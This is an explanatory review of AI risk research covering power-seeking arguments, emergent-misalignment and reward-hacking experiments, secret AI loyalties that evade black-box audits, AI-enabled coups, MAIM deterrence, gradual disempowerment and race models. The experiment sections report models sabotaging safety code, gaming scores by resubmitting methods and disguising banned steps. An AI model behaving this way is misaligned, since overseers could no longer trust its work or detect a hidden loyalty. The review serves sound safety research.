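Some critics point out that intelligent humans are often not especially interested in power. Carlsmith replied that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people will devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Laws, moral scruples and living among people of similar ability also do much to restrain humans, and a very capable AI system might have none of these limits.

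The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a system's history, since power would be useful to the system however it got its goals. The argument therefore still applies if, as others argue, humans want power because evolution selected for it and AI systems will have a different history. Carlsmith took more seriously the related point that developers can penalise power-seeking throughout training, whereas nothing in evolution was aimed at preventing it. Such training may work well, which is one reason he gave the premise that building safe systems would be much harder a probability of only 40%.

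In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view that AI is something like a separate species that might escape control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they accept that AI could transform society, but they expect any transformation to be slow. In slides of the same title, based on the paper, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and spreading those products through the economy. A model's test results are weak evidence of whether a product built on it will be useful.

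Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a company would hand important decisions to a system that badly misinterprets instructions, because the system would first have to prove itself in less important work, where its faults would show. They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They warn that drastic measures to prevent a loss of control would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

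*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It also disputes the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

Slow adoption would make Carlsmith's later premises less likely because it would leave more time to notice and correct failures, but it has less effect on whether training produces the wrong goals. AI companies can also use new systems in their own research long before the rest of the economy adopts them. Gradual testing in ordinary work protects well against a system that misunderstands its instructions, since its mistakes would be obvious, but less well against one that understands them and behaves well only while being tested. How likely such a system is remains a central disagreement, and experiments have begun to provide some evidence.

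### What experiments have found

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI (2023)* found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of a system seeking power in the way Carlsmith feared. Later experiments have shown that bad behaviour learned on a narrow task can spread to unrelated ones.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer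 security class. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the insecure code, not just on the code itself.

Those researchers chose the bad examples themselves. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, came closer to the way companies actually train models. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be vulnerable to such cheating. One trick was to end a program early so that failed tests appeared to pass.

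When the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other kinds of misalignment. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model kept cheating. As with the security class, the same behaviour had different effects depending on whether the context made it seem acceptable.

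MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the documents and picked vulnerable tasks, so their results show that cheating can spread into wider misalignment, but not how often it does so in ordinary training. Betley and colleagues mostly measured what a model wrote in answer to questions, which is weak evidence about what it would do if it had real power.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents as researchers and found cheating that nobody had intended. They checked all 1,601 methods the agents proposed and flagged 39, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score through random variation, which exploits the same effect as the 1,000 plans. In others, agents built training data that imitated the tests, or they disguised a step that the rules banned. Some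 cases involved more than one of these tactics.

These results make it more plausible that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, even in some of the most capable models of their time. They give much less support to the later premises in Carlsmith's argument. None of these systems gained lasting power, and the researchers noticed the behaviour and sometimes found a simple way to reduce it. Such experiments cannot show whether governments and companies would respond as well to a failure in a much more capable system already in wide use.

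### The technical research agenda

Research on these problems began with fairly general questions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing systems from exploiting flaws in a reward, supervising work that takes a lot of effort to check, exploring safely, and coping with unfamiliar conditions. Karnofsky (2016) recommended it as a guide to the work he most wanted to fund. In 2017, Dewey emphasised reward learning, which tries to give systems objectives that are hard to write down, and reliability research, which tries to make sure systems keep working as intended in new conditions. These two areas correspond closely to the problems of inadequate feedback and misgeneralisation.

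By 2021, Open Philanthropy was asking for work in four directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, understanding the inner workings of neural networks, and making AI truthful and honest. Its 2025 call for technical research, issued before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, listed 21 areas in five groups, with the funder's favourites in italics.

| Group | Research areas |
|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | *Inputs that trigger misbehaviour*; *control evaluations*; *planted faults and other stress tests*; *alternatives to training on hostile inputs*; removing dangerous knowledge |
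| Sophisticated misbehaviour | *Pretending to be aligned during training*; *hidden meanings in a model's written reasoning*; whether models have stable values; whether they can hide dangerous behaviour; tricking human raters |
| Model transparency | *Practical uses of interpretability*; monitoring a model's internal activity; finding the concepts it represents; simplified models for study; moving more reasoning into words; interpretability benchmarks; more transparent designs |
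| Trust from first principles | *Estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour*; theory of what training tends to produce |
| Other approaches | Clearer thinking about the risks; new ways to align superintelligence |

The listed research is meant to keep systems of roughly human ability under control if they take over much of the work people now do with computers. It is also meant to find methods that would still work on systems far beyond human ability. Such systems might deceive the people who rate them or recognise when they are being tested, so the funder did not expect ordinary engineering to be enough.

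Machine-learning researchers can do much of this work with skills they already have. They can plant a fault in a model, train it in several ways and measure which method removes the fault. Many of the failures occur in existing models, so researchers can test their ideas before transformative AI exists. They also don't need access to governments or secret military plans. Coefficient Giving invited applications from people who had barely thought about the subject, because it had seen many researchers switch to safety and do useful work within a few years.

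Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for three areas: clearer thinking about the risks, new ways to align superintelligence, and more transparent designs. The first two, at least, are harder to break into experiments with quick results. The funder also acknowledged that its list favoured subjects its staff knew well, so the ranking is not a neutral measure of importance.

AI agents can now do some of the research whose results are easier to measure. In an August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and made-up facts, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them out. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

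The scoring made it difficult to succeed by exploiting a single test. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, so a method got zero overall if it failed to improve on just one of the benchmarks. They rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one further benchmark from the agents. On that benchmark, the agents' top method improved on the original model for all ten failures. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

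For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to revise it after seeing results. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150 noisy ones, so it probably overstates how good the method was. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results.

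In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the same ten failures, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

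All of this depends on being able to measure the failure. If a problem is so new or rare that nobody has built a test for it, agents have nothing to optimise against. If a problem appears only over days of work, agents can still make progress, but progress may be slower because each attempt takes much longer to check. A system that pursues power only after years of good behaviour would be even harder to test for. Chen and colleagues proposed training models to predict which failures the next generation of AI will have, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

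## How the choices of companies and states cause harm when AI works as intended

Even if alignment research succeeded and every AI system reliably did what its operators wanted, a catastrophe could still happen in at least three ways. A small group might use AI systems to seize power, states might go to war over them, or most people might slowly lose their influence without anyone intending it.

### Why a coup needs helpers

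Rulers who want to break the law need soldiers to obey them, officials to process their orders and employees to keep services running. Any of these people can refuse, resign or warn others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the same work without objecting.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, described two kinds of coup in episode 46 of AXRP (2025). In a military coup, officers use troops to take over suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on their power one by one, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters.

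A small part of an army can be enough for a coup. Davidson based this point on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and so try to end up on the winning side. A regime that most soldiers dislike can last as long as each of them expects the others to defend it. Plotters try to change that expectation by capturing a radio station, announcing that the senior generals support them, and relying on everyone's silence to make the announcement look true. Some call the generals to a meeting, tell them they have all already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

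New rulers still need people to cooperate after taking power. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. He thought a government with sufficiently capable AI might instead replace the people who refused to work with it.

Suppose an illegal order needs 20 officers to carry it out, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model with the same 10% chance of refusing replace them, the copies will probably all decide the same way, so the chance of full compliance is closer to 90%. Singh's account makes clear that real officers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent either. But a leader could perhaps retrain a model to be less reluctant, which he can't do with officers. The uniformity would protect the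 public if developers had trained the model to refuse illegal orders, since every copy would then refuse.

### Loyal systems and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three things that would make a takeover easier: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

Open loyalty could come about legally. American soldiers are strongly attached to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so a president would find it very hard to get their help with a coup. Davidson pointed out that current law might allow the armed forces to program military robots to follow only the commander-in-chief's instructions. Each purchase of such robots would look like ordinary modernisation, but together the purchases would replace the soldiers who might have refused to take part in a coup.

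A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its official users while favouring a hidden person or group. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), foreign governments might want such loyalties in order to compromise an enemy's weapons, and executives of leading AI companies may be unusually tempted to create them if their systems suddenly become much more capable. If a company uses its AI to build the next generation, a loyalty could pass to later systems, including those the company sells to the government. Davidson thought that it might be enough for 10% of systems to be disloyal if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

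Exclusive access to AI can help a leader carry out an executive coup even if the systems are completely honest about whom they serve. Such a coup is usually a long contest between the leader and the courts, parties and officials who resist. If only the leader's side has AI that can plan political strategy, find legal loopholes and persuade wavering opponents, that side has a large advantage at every stage.

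The table shows several ways these factors can combine. It draws partly on *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

| Pathway | How it would work | Who is best placed to try it |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Automated forces obey one official, even when the orders are illegal | Head of state or senior official |
| Secret loyalty | Systems pass their tests, then side with a hidden group in a crisis | Company leaders, a foreign state, a faction in government |
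| Hacking | A group far ahead in cyberattack disables or takes over military systems | A leading AI company or state |
| A new armed force | AI designs and helps to build weapons outside the existing chain of command | A company or state with a very large lead |
| Executive coup | AI replaces reluctant officials and helps to remove legal checks | Head of state |

Taking over one government falls far short of controlling everyone's future. 80,000 Hours calls a successful power grab an important step towards that outcome, or perhaps the last step if power is already concentrated. A power grab could become a lasting catastrophe because the usual ways that regimes end might stop working. Workers could not strike effectively if machines did all the work, and rebels could not overcome an automated army. A dictator's death might change little if AI systems kept carrying out the dictator's wishes,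 and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

### How strong the case is

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, notes that democracies now erode more often because their executives gather power than because of a classic coup. Davidson's main example was Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. He also mentioned Hungary, where he saw checks and balances being gradually removed. Such cases show that a determined leader can defeat strong institutions, but the process takes years and can fail along the way. Opponents of Venezuela's president, for example, briefly detained him before he returned to office and won re-election.

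None of these cases involved advanced AI. They show which obstacles have stopped would-be dictators, but the claim that AI could remove those obstacles is a prediction. The record of mature democracies is less reassuring than it seems, because their armies and ministries consisted of people. *AI Integrity* also relies on history when it cites the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron. Those frauds are good evidence that executives sometimes abuse unchecked power, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can hide a loyalty in an AI model.

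Experiments now offer some direct evidence on that point. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers gave test models secret loyalties, and auditors without access to the models' inner workings mostly failed to detect them. Other signs are weaker. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War "a warning shot", but an open dispute may equally be a sign that neither side controls the other. In a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, 350 experts named democratic backsliding among their top concerns, along with the danger that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

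The best reason to doubt that someone could use AI to seize power is that power today is spread among parties, courts, companies, voters and foreign governments, and nearly all of them would lose from a takeover. 80,000 Hours accepts that they would fight hard to keep their influence. It also accepts that AI research may not speed itself up enough to give one developer a big lead, and that a plotter might hesitate to rely on AI for fear that it would turn on its owner. Successful alignment would remove that fear. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that a ruler who depends on AI also depends on whoever supplies it, and the supplier could become a new rival.

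The reply is that people can resist only what they notice in time. A small group could hide what its best systems can do, events might move too fast for anyone without those systems to follow, and the AI advisers that citizens consult could be biased towards the companies that made them. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied part of the argument. Much therefore depends on whether legislatures, courts and journalists get AI about as good as the government's and can see how the government uses its own.

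### Why a defensive state might strike first

The second route can start with a country that fears AI will reveal where its missile submarines are, even if no one wants to dominate anyone else.

The position could change quickly. In a hypothetical example, a country has four missile submarines at sea, and its rival has the same chance of finding each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all four | Chance that at least one survives |
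|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 6% | 94% |
| 90% | 66% | 34% |
| 99% | 96% | 4% |

Even in the third row, an attacker would run a 34% risk of losing several cities, which a sane government would probably not accept. This is a good reason to think deterrence is sturdier than talk of tracking submarines suggests. But the country that owns the submarines does not know which row describes its situation. If it suspects the last row does, it may use its weapons early in a crisis or attack the tracking system. The independence assumption also matters, because a single breakthrough in sensors could expose all four submarines at once.

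A state might also fear AI that threatens no particular weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, warn that fast progress in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They worry most about a state getting superintelligence first and using it to invent weapons faster than anyone can respond.

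Whether a short lead could become that large depends on how progress speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead grows in proportional terms even when both sides follow the same path. Suppose that capability Y grows at a rate of kY², where k is a constant. Then Y = 1/(k(T − t)), where t is the time in years and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity for the side that is behind. If the leader is three months ahead, then:

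leader's capability / follower's capability = (T − t) / (T − t − 0.25)

Two years before T, the leader is only 1.14 times as capable. The ratio rises to 2 when six months remain and 4 when four months remain. If capability instead grew exponentially, doubling every year, a three-month lead would always make the leader 1.19 times as capable. The formula exaggerates the last stage, since no real process reaches infinity, but it shows why a government might worry even if it is only a few months behind.

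The leading state could promise never to abuse its advantage, but the promise would be hard to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, remark that Russia would not rely on American assurances of peaceful use. The weaker side can expect its position to get worse each month, so if it is ever going to act, it has a reason to do so soon. The stronger side knows this and has a reason to prepare for an attack. Those preparations look threatening to the weaker side, so the situation could lead to war even if neither government is aggressive.

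### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the same fear to keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and go as far as bombing data centres if milder measures failed. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

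Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage is already believable because data centres for advanced AI are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt. They want states to make the threat more predictable by discussing which activities would provoke sabotage, agreeing on how responses would escalate, and letting each other inspect data centres. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help.

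The analyst Peter Wildeford rejects the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and his colleague Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could get a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage. Under the growth formula, Wildeford and Delaney are right about the lead if progress stays exponential, but a gap of months may be enough if progress accelerates sharply.

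Iskander Rehman and colleagues, of the research organisation RAND, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project is certain to lose it, while one that carries on loses it only if the sabotage works, so carrying on seems at least as good. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state that won't stop, because it slows the project, raises its cost and pushes it towards less dangerous methods. Another answer is that giving up becomes the better choice if the state gets something in return, such as proof that its rival has stopped too, which makes inspections more important to the plan than bombs.

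Timing is another difficulty. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, says in *Refining MAIM* that MAIM depends on there being some stage of progress that rivals can observe and interrupt early enough to prevent systems smarter than humans. There may be no such stage if the decisive advance is a better algorithm that leaves no trace outside the laboratory.

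Critics also fear that bad intelligence would lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence creates this danger and that MAIM only tries to manage it. That is a fair account of why states would be afraid. But they also hope that governments will become more accepting of sabotage as self-defence, which could make a mistaken attack more likely.

Other proposals try to give states less reason to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the danger comes from states expecting the first to build AGI to gain an enormous and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience,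 together with restraint and reassurance on both sides. Both proposals work best if a state that comes second can still protect itself, which Hendrycks and Khoja doubt.

Most of the evidence in this debate comes from nuclear history. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, while critics of MAIM compare it to the Cold War. Both comparisons show how states behave when they fear a weapon, but neither shows how large an advantage AI would give. Slow adoption could make war less likely. If armies need years to turn a better model into better weapons, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as normal technology would suggest, a rival has time to catch up. But governments act on what they expect, so a belief in a decisive lead could start a war even if it is false.

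### Losing influence when nobody takes it

The third route to harm involves no plotters or enemies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. David Krueger, one of its co-authors, had earlier compared most existential risk from AI to climate change.

One argument starts from the reasons economies and governments serve people at all. Some are deliberate controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and others are side effects of needing people. Companies have to pay workers, and governments depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers, so both have a selfish interest in keeping people reasonably healthy, educated and content. That interest fades if AI does the work instead.

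Suppose a company replaces its staff with cheaper AI systems that do exactly what its managers ask. Competitors have to do the same or go out of business. Wages fall as a share of the economy, so the government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and gives more weight to what they want. It also uses AI to run its own offices, which leaves fewer officials who could object to a bad policy. Meanwhile, AI systems produce more of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions. Each change makes the others easier, because wealth buys political influence, politics shapes the rules of the market, and culture affects what voters will accept. Eventually people may still have the right to vote but little power to make anyone act on the result.

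Countries that live off oil are a partial parallel. Their rulers can often pay for the state without taxing citizens much, and many are autocrats. Longview Philanthropy uses "intelligence resource curse" for the possibility that income from AI would have the same effect. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its people to work as teachers, engineers and soldiers, while *Gradual Disempowerment* is about a world in which no country needs its people's work.

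It is uncertain how near that world is. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human task by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording strongly influenced the answers. AI has also advanced quickly since the survey. Earlier waves of automation created new jobs, but those machines replaced particular skills and left people to do the rest. If machines could do the rest too, automation would no longer create new jobs for people.

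Slow change also gives societies time to respond. While their votes still count, voters who see their wages fall can demand taxes on AI companies or laws that reserve certain decisions for people. Aligned AI might help by giving every citizen an assistant that explains where events are leading. On this view, gradual disempowerment is unlikely once alignment succeeds.

But knowing about a problem does not give anyone the means to solve it. A manager may understand that replacing workers harms society, and still go bankrupt if he or she refuses to do so. A country that slows down may fall behind its rivals. The disagreement is about whether better advice would let people reach and enforce agreements that they now fail to reach, before they lose the leverage to enforce them.

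### Strategic risk or misaligned institutions?

Writers also disagree about what to call this danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls economies, cultures and states misaligned when they stop serving human interests. Hendrycks and colleagues treat gradually handing decisions over to AI as a form of loss of control. Dewey's narrower definition of misalignment would not cover the company example, where every system obeys its operators.

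No major actor makes a decisive choice, so the danger does not fit Dewey's strategic risk perfectly either, and structural risk describes it best. Still, the broader sense of "misalignment" is useful because it prompts people to ask whether an institution's incentives match the interests of the people it affects, much as a safety researcher asks whether a reward matches what the designers wanted. Calling the risk strategic raises the question of who could change those incentives, which a legislature that wanted to act would also need to answer.

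The broad label "misalignment" could also lead funders to expect machine-learning researchers to solve the problem, but no improvement to a company's AI would make the company need workers again.

### What strategic research tries to find out

In 2017, Dewey described the central question of the strategy field as which policies and strategies governments, companies and other influential actors should follow in different scenarios. For example, if a short lead in AI soon becomes overwhelming, governments need inspections before anyone gets close to that lead. If rivals can catch up easily, making their infrastructure harder to damage may do more good, and threats of sabotage may only cause alarm.

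Allan Dafoe has since given a fuller account of the subject, which he calls AI governance. It has a descriptive part, on the institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use AI, and a normative part, on how humanity should manage the change. Dafoe says researchers should consider three possible futures for AI: a single superintelligent system, a varied "ecology" of many AI systems, and a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity. In the first, a handful of leading laboratories are the most important subject to study. Studying the other two requires people who understand taxation, competition law, nuclear deterrence and many other subjects.

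Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research lies outside its published results, in the expertise, contacts and credibility that researchers gain from doing it. He doesn't expect researchers to write a plan today that a government can carry out years later. His example is the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others foresee the need for such control, but the negotiations depended on details that nobody could have known in advance. The most serious American plan relied on having people like the physicist Robert Oppenheimer available to work on it. The plan still failed, so the example supports the need for experts more clearly than it shows that they are enough.

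### Longview's twelve priorities

In 2026, Longview called for proposals for research on extreme power concentration, one of these dangers. It listed twelve priority areas, in no order of importance, and preferred projects that would produce something useful within months. Typical grants were to start at between $100,000 and $2 million a year.

| Area | Examples of the work |
|---|---|
| Foundational research | Describing the threats; comparing remedies; designing institutions that keep control divided |
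| Situation monitoring | Tracking relations between governments and AI companies, and how officials use AI |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Finding hidden loyalties; securing the training process |
| Company policies | Limits on what companies supply to governments; published rules for government models |
| Law-following AI | Deciding what obeying the law should mean for an AI system, and making it reliable |
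| Oversight of AI in government | Purchasing rules, records and tools for legislatures, courts and watchdogs |
| Autonomous weapons | Chains of command that avoid excessive central control; international agreements |
| Mass surveillance | Model laws; disclosure of data that governments buy; alternatives that protect privacy |
| Political economy | Studying falling wages, lost tax revenue and ways to share income from AI |
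| AI tools for citizens | Expert help for journalists, judges and voters; tools for public debate |
| Computing power in democracies | Research on where data centres are and how this affects the distribution of power |
| Field building | Training, mentoring, events and public materials |

Most of the list is about seizures of power, though the area on political economy is close to the concerns in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The list includes almost nothing about war between states, and the call leaves crisis escalation out of its discussion of autonomous weapons.

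*AI integrity* is the most technical of the areas. A company could compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model and file it with an independent registry, so an inspector could later check whether anyone had changed the model. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was taken. Longview therefore also suggests records of the training data and process that outsiders can audit, limits on access to the data and the model, and exercises in which one team tries to defeat the safeguards. It warns applicants that a government could misuse the same controls to direct how companies train their models.

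*Law-following AI* is meant to counter open loyalty. A model could refuse illegal orders, as a human officer might, but its designers have to decide what counts as illegal. They must decide whether it should refuse an order that looks valid but that it predicts a court would strike down, which would put its own legal judgment ahead of its superior's. Other orders may be legal domestically but break international law or help someone concentrate power. Longview asked for research on such conflicts and on systems that could report illegal requests. Even a model that handled all these conflicts well would offer limited protection against an executive coup, because a leader who controls the legislature can change the law first.

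*Oversight of AI in government* deals with what happens when software replaces officials. Human bureaucracies are slow, and their members can object, resign or go to the press, which limits what a government can do. To make up for losing those limits, Longview suggests that the law treat the conversations and activity logs of government AI systems as official records. Agencies would have to keep these records, and judges could control access to them. Longview also wants legislators and inspectors to have capable AI of their own, especially for watching over defence and intelligence agencies, where outsiders see least. It planned to concentrate on democracies because it thought changing how authoritarian governments use AI would be much harder.

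## How competition makes misaligned systems more likely

Early in 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

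The engineers gave up a working safeguard because it put them at a disadvantage. Strategic risk adds to misalignment risk mainly because people who fear losing do less to make their systems behave as intended. For the same reason, developers of much more capable AI could skip the work that would reveal or correct a wrong goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would also leave less time for alignment research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

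### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, used game theory to work out how much safety competitors would give up. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

- *Capability* (c) is how good the team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
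- *Safety* (s) is the level of precaution the team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- *Enmity* (e) is how much the team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, its skill c minus its level of precautions s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The larger μ is, the more skill counts compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a weak team can beat a strong one by dropping its precautions.

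Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose that there are two teams, and the leader's capability is greater by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a level just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, which is also its expected payoff. If the rival lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s and the rival values that success at 1 − e. The rival therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

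s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, or equivalently s ≤ d/e

The leader chooses as much safety as it can without losing, which is d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − d/e, or zero if the leader can choose complete safety without losing.

| Leader's advantage (d) | Disaster if e = 1 | Disaster if e = 0.5 | Disaster if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
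| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, where e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The rival could win with safety just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2, but it also gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by losing, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety to win. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the rival could win with safety of almost 0.3, for a payoff of almost 0.3. It would get only 0.25 by losing, so it would lower its safety enough to win.

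At e = 1, the rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it would take any chance of winning, however small. The leader has to give up most of its safety to stay ahead of such a rival, which is why it would knowingly accept an 80% chance of disaster, even though that risk seems absurd.

The formula also gives the most safety the leader can choose and still win, but fear can make it choose less. If the leader in the middle row expects its rival to take no precautions, it has to choose 0.2 or less to avoid losing, even at e = 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 80% instead of 60%. A team's reputation for recklessness can therefore make disaster more likely even if that team never wins.

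### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over all the capabilities that teams might have. They compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each knows only its own, or each knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
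|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every case that Armstrong and colleagues compare. They were surprised to find that the race is always safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and teams that know they are close have a reason to undercut each other on safety.

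Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. If skill and enmity both matter less, making everyone's capability public can be safer than having teams know only their own. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when teams know only their own.

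### What later models changed

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Luck plays a part in real research, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the weaker side some chance. With two states, the chance that the one ahead wins is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here the lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and m measures how strongly the lead determines who wins. If one of two equal states cuts its safety by 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to only 55% when m = 1, but to 98% when m = 20. A state therefore gains much more from cutting safety when m is high, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that such races are usually more dangerous.

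Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less. They cite Albert Einstein, who regretted supporting the atomic bomb project and wrote that he would not have supported it if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

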